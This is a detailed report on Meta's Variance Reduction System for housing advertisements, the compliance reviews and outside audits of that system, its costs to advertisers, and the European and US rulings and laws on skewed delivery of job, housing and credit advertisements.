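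Chance accounts for little of this slack, at least for sex. If a coin toss decided whether each impression went to a man or a woman, almost all advertisements with 1,000 impressions would have a variance of 5 per cent or less, as would about 93 per cent of those with 300. The target is for 84.5 per cent of larger advertisements to meet that limit. The role of chance is harder to judge for race, because there are four groups and the privacy noise adds to the measured skew.

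The improvement between 2023 and 2024 is probably real, but the two results are not quite comparable. In 2023, Meta counted only advertisements that both began and ended within the four-month period. From 2024, it counted every advertisement that ended in the period, which added longer campaigns.

The reports also give no figure for what coverage would have been without the system, and the compliance data contain no comparison group of housing advertisements that ran without it. The Justice Department concluded in January 2023 that the system would "substantially reduce" the variances, but the data show only that Meta met its targets, not how much the system contributed to that result.

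### What Guidehouse could check

Meta proposed Guidehouse as reviewer, and the Justice Department consented. Meta pays Guidehouse's fees. The settlement barred both sides from proposing anyone who had already worked for either of them on the matter. If Guidehouse found that Meta had missed its targets in two consecutive periods, the parties could start a formal dispute, which might end in court.

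For each review, Meta supplied a table with one row per housing advertisement, showing the number of potential and actual impressions for each group. A coded identifier replaced the advertisement's own. Guidehouse recalculated the variance of every advertisement and then the coverage. *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (Guidehouse, 2024), which covers May to August of that year, reports no difference between Guidehouse's results and Meta's on any of the eight measures.

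That agreement shows that Meta's arithmetic was correct. It is much weaker evidence that the counts were right, because Meta and Guidehouse started from the same table. Guidehouse had no user-level data from the real campaigns, and Imana and colleagues note that it ran no test advertisements and received no information on costs.

To examine the earlier steps, Guidehouse created an artificial population of 10 million users and 10,000 housing advertisements and had Meta process it. Guidehouse found that Meta's method of sampling eligible users, usually about 6,000 for each advertisement, introduced no bias, and that Guidehouse's own estimates of race were consistent with Meta's. Because the users were artificial, the test cannot show how accurately Meta estimates the race of real users.

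Guidehouse could measure some gaps in the real data. Meta leaves out impressions for users who do not report being male or female, and for users whose race it cannot estimate, such as those whose postcode it does not know. In about 1.7 per cent of advertisements, the impressions counted by sex and by race differed by more than 20 per cent. As a worst case, Guidehouse recalculated coverage as if these advertisements, and others with gaps in the data, had all failed. For race at the 10 per cent threshold, coverage of advertisements with at least 300 impressions fell from 83.8 to 83.0 per cent, still above the target of 80.1.

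Guidehouse also checked whether the privacy noise could make Meta's results look better than they were. Noise can raise coverage if many advertisements have a variance just above a threshold, since some will drop below it by chance. This was not the case in 2024, when more advertisements were just below a threshold than just above it. Noise can also reduce the measured variance of advertisements with very few impressions, because Meta does not let a count fall below zero. Guidehouse judged this reasonable. It also accepted the 50 per cent cut-off for estimating race, although changing the cut-off changed coverage in the artificial data.

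### Who pays

Meta has said very little about the system's cost, and its January 2023 paper gives no estimate for the company or its advertisers. In the paper, Meta argues that changing the multiplier need not change the price of an advertisement, which also depends on rival advertisements and on quality.

This is true of an auction that the advertisement would have won anyway. The boost matters in the other auctions, where a rival has offered more and either the advertiser or Meta has to cover the difference. In the example from the start, an employer bids 6 cents for everyone, wins men for 4 cents each and loses women to a retailer that bids 8. Its $4 budget reaches 100 men and no women. If a boost wins the employer the women and it pays the full 8 cents for each, the same $4 buys 33 women and 33 men. If Meta charges only the 6 cents the employer bid and forgoes the other 2, the $4 buys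 40 of each.

| | Women reached | Men reached |
|---|---|---|
| No system | 0 | 100 |
| Employer pays the full price of the boost | 33 | 33 |
| Meta charges no more than the employer's own bid | 40 | 40 |

The settlement does not limit how much the system may cost advertisers or set a minimum number of people an advertisement must reach. Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside Meta and concluded that advertisers bear the cost.

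On its own costs, Meta reports only that several dozen specialists spent much of several years on fairness across the advertising system. It is also concerned about losing business. Meta argues that if one platform restricts these advertisements and others do not, advertisers will move to the others, where the skew will continue. Meta has an obvious interest in making this argument, but the contest and auction models do leave out the possibility that advertisers switch platforms.

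### Since the agreement's end date

The last published results cover May to August 2024. The Justice Department's page on the case, dated January 21, 2025, lists five Guidehouse reports, the latest updated in December 2024. On the earlier timetable, a sixth report would have followed around March 2025.

Either side would have had to apply to the court to end the agreement early or change it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's listing of the court's docket on November 3, 2025 showed no entry after January 2023, so neither had applied by then. A limited search in late 2026 found no notice that the agreement had ended early after that date or been extended. If nothing changed, the agreement expired on June 27, 2026, along with Meta's duty to meet the targets and pay for a reviewer.

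Upturn and Imana and colleagues both described the system as running in 2025. It is unclear whether Meta has kept it since. Meta kept its targeting limits for job and credit advertisers after the 2019 settlement's term ended, which is some reason to expect it to keep this system too. But anyone can check in Meta's advertising tools whether an employer can still target by sex, whereas the controller works inside the auctions and an advertiser would not notice if Meta switched it off.

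## An outside test of Meta's system: reach and cost

In 36 tests, Imana and colleagues bought the same advertisement twice, once with the Variance Reduction System and once without. They found that the system made delivery much more even by race, but that the same money reached about a tenth fewer people.

### How the researchers switched the system on

Meta applies the system to any advertisement that the advertiser declares as housing, employment or credit. The researchers could not run a real housing advertisement without the label, because Meta might have rejected it and their later advertisements. So they used advertisements for other things and ran two copies of each, one unlabeled and one declared as housing.

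The researchers picked six advertisements that they expected to reach a skewed audience or that came from fields with a risk of discrimination. One was for a hair product associated with Black women, one for golf, two for education, one for insurance and one for a financial product.

The researchers ran each copy for 24 hours with a $20 budget and clicks as the objective. They built the audience lists from North Carolina voter records, which give each voter's race and sex. Each list had 30,000 people, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. As in the earlier audits, the researchers inferred each viewer's race from where the viewer saw the advertisement.

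They tested every advertisement for skew by race and by sex, using three audiences for each, for a total of 36 pairs. Every copy got at least 1,100 impressions, with an average of about 1,500, and the settlement's targets apply from 300 impressions.

The two copies in a pair went to different people, because otherwise they would have bid against each other. Competing advertisers may therefore have wanted one audience more than the other. Such chance differences mostly cancel out over 36 pairs, but they could decide the result of any one pair.

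### Skew by race and by sex

Without the system, variance by race was above 10 per cent in all 18 pairs. With it, variance was below 10 per cent in all 18 and below 5 per cent in 15. Variance by sex needed much less correction, as it was already below 5 per cent in 15 of the 18 pairs without the system.

To calculate variance, the researchers needed the eligible ratio, which advertisers cannot see. They estimated it from the average audience of all the copies that ran with the system, which was 42 per cent Black and 45 per cent male. This method is partly circular, because it assumes that the system meets its target on average. If the system always sent too few impressions to Black users, the estimated Black share would also be too low, and the measured variance would still look small.

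A separate check suggests the estimate is about right. Meta matched more of the white voters than the Black voters on the lists to accounts, and more of the women than the men. Although the lists were balanced, the audiences it could reach were about 43 per cent Black and 45 per cent male. The skew by race without the system was also large enough that a small error in the baseline would not remove it.

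Imana and colleagues suggest that paired tests like theirs would strengthen Guidehouse's reviews, which rely on Meta's own counts. Meta could still attribute any mismatch between a test and its own figures to the noise it adds for privacy, because it has not published how much noise it adds or how many impressions the system counts between adjustments.

### Fewer people for the same money

On average across the 36 pairs, the copy with the system reached 9.82 per cent fewer people, and reaching 1,000 different people cost 12.02 per cent more. Both figures measure the same effect. If the copy with the system reaches 20 per cent fewer people for the same money in one pair, its cost per person is 25 per cent higher. If the two copies in a second pair perform equally, the average across both pairs is a 10 per cent fall in reach and a 12.5 per cent rise in cost.

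The researchers looked more closely at the hair product, comparing reach by race on three audiences and by sex on three. In four of the six comparisons, both groups saw less of the advertisement with the system on, which is levelling down. In a fifth, one group lost a good deal of exposure and the other did not gain a matching amount.

The first published version of the paper contained a miscalculation of reach and cost among men. Imana and colleagues have corrected the error and report that their conclusions stand. Three of the four cases of levelling down are comparisons between men and women, so they depend on the corrected figures.

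Meta had argued in 2023 that adjusting an advertiser's bids need not change what the advertiser pays, but the advertiser in this test paid more per person. Imana and colleagues recommend that Meta share the cost, either by changing how it sets prices for these advertisements or by requiring the system to deliver at least as many impressions as before.

The 12 per cent figure may not hold for real housing advertisements. The researchers deliberately chose advertisements likely to skew, and a campaign that is already nearly balanced needs less correction. Ali and colleagues found that the mix of viewers also changes with the daily budget, so a $20 test is a poor guide to a campaign that spends thousands.

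The housing label switches on the system and also limits the data used for delivery, because Meta keeps inputs based on protected attributes out of the software that delivers housing, employment and credit advertisements. The labelled copies may therefore have had less accurate click predictions as well as adjusted bids, and the weaker predictions could account for some of the extra cost.

### Job and credit labels

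Imana and colleagues ran the hair advertisement on three audiences under each label to test whether the system worked as well for the employment and credit advertisements that Meta had chosen to include.

| Label | Black share of the audience | Distance from the estimated eligible ratio (42%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60–65% | 18–23 points |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% | 13–18 points |
| Housing | 43–44% | 1–2 points |

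The system removed nearly all the skew under the housing label but left most of it under the other two, where variance stayed above the 10 per cent threshold that the settlement uses for housing.

The test used only one advertisement, for a hair product, so the copy labelled as a job may not have been delivered as a real vacancy would be. But the copies differed only in their labels, and a slightly wrong baseline would not explain the gap between 44 and 55 per cent. Imana and colleagues conclude that Meta applies looser standards where no court order binds it, and they ask the company to publish its targets for jobs and credit.

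The small improvement under the employment and credit labels may not come from the system, since removing inputs based on protected attributes could have the same effect. Comparing the advertiser's costs under the three labels would help show which explanation is right. The paper reports only the racial mix and the variance for this test, but Imana, Shen and colleagues have published the data in *Research Outputs from External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts*.

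### Counting impressions instead of people

The settlement bases variance on impressions, so showing an advertisement again to the same person counts as much as showing it to someone new. Imana and colleagues give the example of an advertisement that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times. If the eligible audience is half men and half women, variance is zero when measured by impressions but 49 per cent when measured by reach, because 99 per cent of the people who saw the advertisement are men.

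No real campaign is that lopsided, but Lambrecht and Tucker's careers advertisement, which women saw more often than men did, had the same problem on a smaller scale.

Imana and colleagues recommend measuring variance by reach. The baseline would also have to change, because Meta calculates the eligible ratio from impressions. If men use the platform more, the eligible ratio for an audience that is half women might be 60 per cent men. A platform that matched reach to that ratio would show the advertisement to three men for every two women.

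Reach also has a weakness, because it counts someone who saw a job advertisement once the same as someone who saw it ten times. A platform could equalise reach between women and men while showing the advertisement once to each woman and repeatedly to each man. A regulator could require balance on both measures.

### Large and small campaigns count alike

When the Justice Department announced the compliance targets in January 2023, it promised to ensure that the system "addresses and eliminates" discriminatory delivery. But the targets let 19 per cent of advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions exceed the 10 per cent limit for race, and an advertisement with just over 1,000 impressions counts as much as one with a million.

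Meta could therefore meet the target without adjusting its largest campaigns. To estimate how much this might matter, Imana and colleagues used about 33,000 political advertisements that ran in the United States in 2024, because Meta publishes spending and impressions for those. Each had at least 300 impressions, and together they had 1.3 billion.

| Target for variance by race | Advertisements that may miss it | Their share of impressions, if chosen at random | Their share of impressions, if they are the largest |
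|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or less | 19% | 19% | 78.9% |
| 5% or less | 39% | 39% | 90.3% |

The calculation assumes that housing campaigns vary in size as much as political ones do. It shows what the settlement would allow, but Imana and colleagues have no evidence that Meta does this. Meta's results for the summer of 2024 are slight evidence against it, because housing advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions met the 10 per cent limit for race a little more often than all those with at least 300. But these results group campaigns of 2,000 impressions with campaigns of two million, so they provide little evidence about the very largest.

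Imana and colleagues would set separate targets for small and large campaigns and have the reviewer check whether the advertisements that miss the limits are unusually big. Guidehouse could do the basic check without new data, because the table Meta gives it already lists every advertisement's impressions.

Ebadolahi (2025) turns these criticisms into minimum standards in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, an explainer that the campaign group Upturn based on the study. Ebadolahi adds that the rules should cover insurance, education and health care, and that advertisers should be able to see what compliance costs them. Ebadolahi also objects to baselines that depend on past delivery, such as the eligible ratio, in which a group that Meta showed fewer advertisements last month counts for less this month. Korolova and Imana, two of the study's four researchers, gave feedback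 on the explainer, so it is not an independent assessment of their findings.

### Four campaigns instead of one

Imana and colleagues then tried a simpler way to balance an audience, which they call budget splitting. They divided $20 into four $5 campaigns, for Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and compared their combined results with those of one $20 campaign that used Meta's system. They ran this comparison 36 times with the same six advertisements. In the vast majority of comparisons, the split campaigns reached more people in every group and cost less per person reached.

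Timing may explain part of the difference. A split campaign spends money on every group from the start, whereas Meta's system has to detect a skew before correcting it, and in the tests it took a few hours to have an effect. Catching up then costs more because the system has to reach more expensive users. Suppose ten women come online in each half of the day, and reaching them costs 1 cent for the cheapest, 2 for the next and so on up to 10. Reaching the five cheapest in each half costs 30 cents in total, while reaching two in the first half and eight in the second costs 39. If this is the reason, the extra cost should be smaller in campaigns that run for weeks than in a 24-hour test.

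The paper gives reach and cost for the split campaigns but not their variance, and Imana and colleagues caution that equal budgets do not guarantee equal impressions. The paper compares these campaigns with Meta's system, not with an ordinary campaign, so it does not show that balance is free.

Two other experiments suggest that it is not. In Greensboro, Gelauff and colleagues ran a campaign aimed at a list of African American voters on about $100 a day, then replaced it with four campaigns of $25 a day, each aimed at a random quarter of the list. The average cost of a click rose. When they went back to the single campaign for six days, it performed much as it had before. Because the four quarters were alike, the extra cost came from splitting the campaign and not from who was on each list.

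Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, tried splitting Google Search campaigns by sex with a state agency advertising help for people starting businesses. In the agency's original campaign for clicks, men made up 55 per cent of the viewers whose sex Google had estimated. Corpus and Koenecke replaced it with separate campaigns for men and women on equal budgets. Men's share fell to 52.2 per cent, with 49.9 per cent of the spending going to the men's campaign. A view by a woman therefore cost about 10 per cent more than a view by a man, and the agency would have needed to spend about 52 per cent of its money on women to balance the audience.

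The agency's other campaign aimed for people who went on to use the website, and its audience was close to even, at 48.6 per cent male. Equal budgets raised the male share to 52.6 per cent. In both campaigns, an impression cost more under separate targeting than in the original untargeted campaign. The split ran for six weeks and the original for 31, in a different season, so splitting may not account for all of the price difference.

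Separate campaigns for men and women also leave out everyone whose sex Google cannot guess. Google does not let advertisers target this "unknown" group by itself, so Corpus and Koenecke paired it with one sex at a time. They ran a campaign for women alongside one for men and unknowns, then a campaign for men alongside one for women and unknowns. This was cheaper than targeting only men and women, but in the campaign for clicks men's share only fell from 55 to 54.7 per cent, which could easily be chance.

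### Why employers cannot split their own budgets

American employers cannot copy any of these experiments because neither Google nor Meta lets them target by sex. Imana and colleagues could run theirs because they did not run their advertisements under the job, housing or loan labels, and they had voter lists that gave each person's race and sex. Most employers have no such lists.

The number of campaigns also grows quickly as groups are divided further. Two sexes and the four racial groups in Meta's system make eight campaigns. Adding five age bands would make 40, and a $20 budget would leave 50 cents for each.

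Meta could split advertisers' budgets itself. It already estimates race for its variance calculations, and it sells tools that automatically divide an advertiser's budget between campaigns. Imana and colleagues argue that advertisers would find a split budget easier to understand than hidden changes to their bids. But Meta would have to sort individual users by race and sex to decide which budget pays to reach them, whereas its present system adjusts bids without receiving that information.

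They also suggest letting users switch off relevance predictions for housing, job and credit advertisements. This would address skew from click predictions among users who chose the option, but not the skew that arises when a retailer outbids an employer to reach women.

### What Meta earns

Meta earns the same amount from an advertisement with or without the system, as long as it spends the advertiser's whole budget. Suppose the budget is $20 and reaching 1,000 people normally costs $10, so the advertisement reaches 2,000 people. If the system raises the cost to $11.20 per 1,000, the same budget reaches 1,786 people, 214 fewer.

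Imana and colleagues saw only their own campaigns, so they could not observe Meta's total revenue. That also depends on who buys the slots that the advertiser no longer gets. Suppose an employer with a $4 budget bids 6 cents for everyone, and two clothes retailers each bid 8 cents for women and 4 for men. With 100 women and 100 men online, a system that balances the employer's audience and charges it the full price has these effects:

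| | Without the system | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| Women the employer reaches | 0 | 33 |
| Men the employer reaches | 100 | 33 |
| Employer's spending | $4 | $4 |
| Retailers' spending | $8 | $8 |
| Platform revenue | $12 | $12 |

Revenue stays the same whoever wins each slot, because there is always a retailer willing to pay 8 cents for a woman's slot and 4 cents for a man's. The employer's audience shrinks by a third. With only one retailer, nobody would bid against it for the men the employer gives up, and the platform would earn less.

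Advertisers may also change their budgets, which the study held fixed. An employer that still wants to reach 2,000 people has to spend $22.40, and Meta then earns 12 per cent more from it. If employers respond to the higher price by cutting their reach by more than 11 per cent, Meta earns less from them than before. Meta's records would show which response is more common, but the company does not appear to have replied publicly to the study.

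## Rulings and laws on who is shown job and credit advertisements

Meta accepted a numerical limit on skew in who sees housing advertisements when it settled with the Justice Department in 2022, but the judge who approved the settlement did not rule that the law required one. Most discrimination law developed to address deliberate exclusion, such as an employer advertising for men only. Its requirements are much less clear when nobody chose the skew. In 2025, equality bodies in the Netherlands and France found that Facebook had discriminated in such cases, while the American federal government was abandoning the legal doctrine that covers them.

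### The Dutch and French findings on job advertisements

Both cases relied on test advertisements that the campaign group Global Witness bought on Facebook. The advertisements were for real vacancies on the job site Indeed, and their pictures and wording did not suggest either sex, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (2026), an interview with Berty Bannor of the Dutch women's rights group Bureau Clara Wichmann. Global Witness did not target either sex and let Facebook's software choose the viewers.

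The table gives the results Global Witness reported for Britain. The last column applies the measure from Meta's housing settlement, assuming that half the eligible audience were women.

| Job advertised | Who saw it | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanic | 96% men | 46% |
| Nursery nurse | 95% women | 45% |
| Pilot | 75% men | 25% |
| Psychologist | 77% women | 27% |

The looser of the two thresholds in the housing settlement is 10 per cent.

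Global Witness repeated the exercise in other countries, including the Netherlands and France. In the 2022 and 2023 tests, men made up 90.9 per cent of the viewers of advertisements for stereotypically male jobs, and women 78.6 per cent for stereotypically female jobs, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*. This skew occurred even though Meta had barred European employers from targeting by sex in December 2021.

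These tests mix competitive spillover with the effects of the platform's own predictions, so they are weaker evidence about causes than the paired audits by Imana, Korolova and Heidemann. European equality law does not require a claimant to separate the two causes at the start. A practice that looks neutral but puts one sex at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Once a claimant has shown facts that suggest discrimination, the other side has to prove that there was none.

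The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights issued its opinion on 18 February 2025. The claimants' law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira, sets out the reasoning in *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in...*. The Institute held that offering job advertisements on Facebook is a service under Dutch equal treatment law, so Meta's Irish subsidiary, which runs Facebook advertising in Europe, must not discriminate in providing it. It found that the Global Witness tests created a presumption of indirect discrimination and that Meta had not rebutted it. It also held that Meta must monitor how far its software promotes stereotypes and take measures to neutralise them.

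According to MediaLaws, Meta acknowledged that the algorithm can use data on users' sex and did not refute the claim that this could promote stereotyping. That concession might have supported a finding of direct discrimination, which can almost never be justified under European law. The Institute instead found indirect discrimination, which can be established without knowing how the software uses the data.

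France's Défenseur des droits, an independent rights watchdog, ruled on 10 October 2025 that Facebook's algorithm for job advertisements is discriminatory. Two women's organisations, Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures, brought the complaint with Global Witness. The watchdog gave Meta three months to make its display of job advertisements non-discriminatory, according to HCAMag's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*.

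Meta rejected the French decision, Reuters reported in *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). In a statement on the wider dispute, which MediaLaws quotes, Meta said that it does not let advertisers target job advertisements by sex and that it is working with experts on algorithmic fairness. The first point is true but does not address the complaint, since Global Witness never tried to target by sex.

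Neither body is a court, and neither can force Meta to comply, so a claimant who wants an enforceable order would have to sue. The French deadline passed in early 2026. When Anadolu Ajansı interviewed Bannor in October 2026, 20 months after the Dutch opinion, its headline was still about the finding, which suggests, but does not prove, that no court order had followed.

As reported, both decisions also leave open how Meta should balance delivery and who should pay. The duty to neutralise stereotypes, as Prakken d'Oliveira describes it, sets no minimum audience. A platform could therefore satisfy it by showing the mechanic's job to fewer men, which would be levelling down.

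### Disparate impact in the United States

The nearest American equivalent to indirect discrimination is disparate impact, which means that a neutral practice has unequal effects. Suppose a platform shows a warehouse job to 10 per cent of eligible men and 6 per cent of eligible women because its software favours likely clickers. Nobody intended to leave women out, so a claim of deliberate discrimination would probably fail. A disparate-impact claim goes through three steps instead:

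1. The claimant shows that a particular practice caused the gap.
2. The defendant shows that the practice serves a genuine business need.
3. The claimant can still win by showing that another practice would meet the need with a smaller gap.

The first step is difficult because other advertisers partly cause competitive spillover. A platform could argue that its auction treats every bid alike and that the retailers caused the gap. Paired audits are good evidence here because they isolate the platform's own contribution. At the third step, Meta will struggle to argue that no fairer system is possible for job advertisements, because it already runs one for housing.

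The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact claims in employment in 1971, and Congress wrote them into the employment statute in 1991. In 2015 the Court held that such claims also apply to housing. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules. That September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which had received the job advertising complaints against Facebook's customers, moved to close pending charges that rested on disparate impact alone.

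An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so workers can still sue over jobs and tenants over housing. But a woman who never saw an advertisement usually does not know she missed it, and a private claimant lacks an agency's power to demand records before suing. The retreat therefore matters more for advertising than for a written hiring test, because rejected applicants know they took the test.

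It is also unsettled whether a platform is liable at all. The employment statute applies to employers, unions and employment agencies, and Facebook would dispute that it is any of these.

### Credit

The federal government has changed its regulation of lending as well as its enforcement priorities. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements the act through Regulation B, which it amended on 22 April 2026. The amendment took effect on 21 July, according to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026).

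The old regulation contained an "effects test", which let regulators and borrowers challenge a neutral lending practice because of its results. The test dated from 1977, according to the National Consumer Law Center's critical account, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. The CFPB deleted the test and declared in *12 CFR Part 1002* that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability.

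A second change affects advertising more directly. Regulation B forbids lenders to discourage people from applying, and according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), this ban now focuses on statements of intent to discriminate rather than on encouraging statements aimed at certain groups.

| What a lender does | Regulation B before 21 July 2026 | Regulation B now |
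|---|---|---|
| Uses neutral software that shows its loans mostly to white users | Open to challenge under the effects test | No effects test |
| Sends welcoming advertisements only to mostly white areas | Could count as discouraging everyone else | Does not count as discouragement by itself |
| As a for-profit bank, runs a special loan programme for women | Allowed under conditions | Not allowed |

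Meta's and Google's rules against lenders targeting by sex, age or postcode now appear to go further than the federal regulation. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act binds lenders, and a platform that only sells them advertising is not normally a lender. Mortgage advertisements have some extra protection because the Fair Housing Act also covers home loans.

The courts may not accept the CFPB's reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* calls the question unclear. In *Garcia v. Johanns* (2006), a federal appeals court assumed that disparate impact applied under the Act without deciding the point. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2024, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so a borrower who sues can ask the court to decide the question for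 itself. Until a borrower wins such a case, lenders have little reason under federal law to check who sees their advertisements.

### Equal Rights Center v. Meta

With federal agencies stepping back, the main American test of how platforms deliver advertisements is a private lawsuit under local law. The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group in Washington, sued Meta on 11 February 2025. Its *ERC v. Meta Complaint* (2025) alleges that Meta disproportionately steers advertisements for for-profit colleges to Black users and those for public universities to white users. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann had found this pattern in their paired college audits in 2023 and 2024.

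The case concerns only the delivery of advertisements. Brookings' *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case* calls it the first to challenge Meta over discrimination in education advertising. Meta's targeting limits and its delivery system both leave out education.

On 24 July 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court denied Meta's motion to dismiss the case (*Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*). The District's Human Rights Act guarantees everyone "full and equal enjoyment" of the services of a place of public accommodation, and defines such places broadly enough to include businesses with no premises in the city. The center argues that personalised advertising is a service Facebook provides to its users, and that Black users get a worse version of it. Williams found this an "archetypal" claim under the Act.

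Meta argued that a narrower provision should govern, one that forbids publishing an advertisement indicating that somebody will be refused service. On that view, an advertisement without such a message is lawful whoever sees it. Williams rejected the argument because the center was complaining about where Meta sent the advertisements, not their content.

Williams reasoned the same way about Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability as publishers of other people's content. Meta argued that it was immune because colleges wrote the advertisements. Williams followed an earlier ruling in her court that the immunity covers only harm that originates in the third-party content itself. The alleged harm came from the steering, and she held that Meta was not immune merely because there would be nothing to steer if colleges did not advertise.

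For its disparate impact claim, the center had to name a specific practice and connect it to the gap. Williams accepted the delivery algorithm as that practice. Meta had also argued that the complaint showed no *unjustified* impact. The order does not evaluate possible justifications, so Meta can still argue that its predictions show people the advertisements they want.

The center's second claim concerns consumer protection. Meta tells users that it chooses advertisements for their relevance and value, and the center says this misleads Black users if race affects the choice. This claim does not rely on disparate impact, the doctrine that unequal effects can be unlawful, so it could survive even where that doctrine does not.

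The order only allowed the case to continue. Williams had to treat the facts alleged in the complaint as true, and she noted that a remote chance of winning is not a reason to dismiss a case. She gave Meta until 14 August 2025 to file its answer and both sides until 2 September to propose a timetable. The center still had to prove the steering and answer Meta's objection that the center had not said how many Black residents saw the advertisements or were harmed by them.

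### California

A California appeals court had allowed a similar claim in 2023, letting Samantha Liapes sue Facebook under the state's civil rights law over insurance advertisements that she said the company kept from her because of her sex and age. The court also rejected Facebook's Section 230 defence at that stage.

California's employment regulations on automated decision systems took effect on 1 October 2025. They cover software that directs job advertisements to targeted groups, and forbid employers to use a system that discriminates on a protected characteristic, including through its effects. Employers must keep the related records for four years. Evidence that an employer tested for bias, or failed to, can count for or against it in a dispute.

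The regulations do not require equal delivery. An employer whose advertisement reached mostly men would have to defend the practice, as in any disparate-impact case. This could be hard because Meta does not show advertisers how its auctions work. The regulations also cover an employer's agents, including those who recruit applicants, but it is unsettled whether an advertising platform counts as an agent.

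### The European Union's platform and AI rules

The European Union's Digital Services Act bars platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling with sensitive data. The list of sensitive data comes from data protection law and covers race or ethnic origin, political opinions, religion or belief, trade union membership, health, sex life, sexual orientation, and genetic and biometric data. It does not include sex or age, so a platform can use a woman's sex to decide which advertisements she sees without breaking this rule, though a separate rule protects children from profiling. Equality law still covers such targeting, and the Dutch and French bodies applied it to Facebook.

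The largest platforms must also assess and reduce the risks that their systems pose to fundamental rights, including non-discrimination. This duty sets no target for who sees an advertisement.

The AI Act's "high-risk" class includes recruitment systems, and the text specifically mentions placing targeted job advertisements. *Intelligence artificielle, égalité des sexes et discrimination algorithmique* (Lütz, 2026), a set of slides for a legal training course, lists the duties of providers, who must manage risks throughout the system's life, examine their data for bias, keep records and allow for human oversight. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can demand documents and arrange technical tests. That power would have helped the Dutch Institute, which had to rely on advertisements that a campaign group bought.

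The class does not include systems that place advertisements for housing or loans. Meta might also argue that its delivery software is a general advertising system, not one intended for recruitment. That would be difficult to defend, because Meta requires employers to label their job advertisements and then treats those advertisements differently.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. On 26 March 2026 the European Parliament voted to postpone them to 2 December 2027. According to Lütz, the next step was to negotiate with the Council, which represents the member states, so the later date depended on the Council's agreement.

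### Using sex or race to correct a skew

To show a job advertisement to more women, a platform generally has to treat users differently based on whether they are likely to be women. Some men who would have seen the advertisement will then miss it, as happened in the simulation by Baumann and colleagues.

Those who think this correction is lawful in the United States can point out that the auction already treats women and men differently because retailers bid by sex, and that the correction offsets this. They can add that nobody is entitled to see a particular advertisement or loses a job or loan by missing one. The Justice Department also asked for such a system in 2022.

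The opposing argument is that discrimination law protects individuals, not group averages, so a man who isn't shown a vacancy because the software classified him as male has his own complaint. The leading case is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because too few Black candidates would have qualified, and the Supreme Court ruled against the city. The Court held that an employer may not take such a step without strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact.

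Under *Ricci*, a platform that corrects by group can best defend itself by showing that the uncorrected skew would have been illegal. Regulation B no longer supports that defence for loans. The CFPB has also stopped for-profit lenders from basing special programmes on race, colour, national origin or sex, which had been the clearest legal way to favour an under-served group. The defence is stronger for jobs, because the employment statute still covers disparate impact.

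The Court in *Ricci* did accept that an employer may consider fairness to all groups while designing a test, before anyone takes it. A platform therefore probably takes less legal risk by rebuilding its click predictions to reduce skew than by counting viewers by sex and race during a campaign and adjusting bids in response, as Meta's system does. However, rebuilding the predictions does not address competitive spillover.

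European law gives platforms more room to use sex when correcting who sees an advertisement. A platform would struggle to meet the Dutch Institute's duty to neutralise stereotypes without taking sex into account. In 2023 the same Institute told the dating app Breeze that it was both allowed and required to adjust its algorithm to prevent discrimination. The EU's top court has struck down rules that gave women automatic priority for jobs, but it allowed a German state to guarantee interviews to qualified women where they were under-represented. Correcting who sees a job advertisement may be easier to justify than guaranteeing interviews, because it comes earlier in hiring and has less influence on who gets the job.

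Racial skew is harder to address in Europe because race counts as sensitive data. The AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems process such data to find and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary and where other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The Parliament's March 2026 amendments would extend this permission to lower-risk systems. Neither the Act nor the amendments lift the Digital Services Act's ban on using race to decide who sees an advertisement. A platform might therefore be able to measure a racial skew in Europe but have no lawful way to correct it user by user.

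Meta's American design might avoid part of the problem, because its controller never receives a user's race. But the Equal Rights Center argues in its complaint that steering by "proxies" for race is also discrimination. If the court agrees, a white user who missed out on a flat because of the controller could make the same argument.
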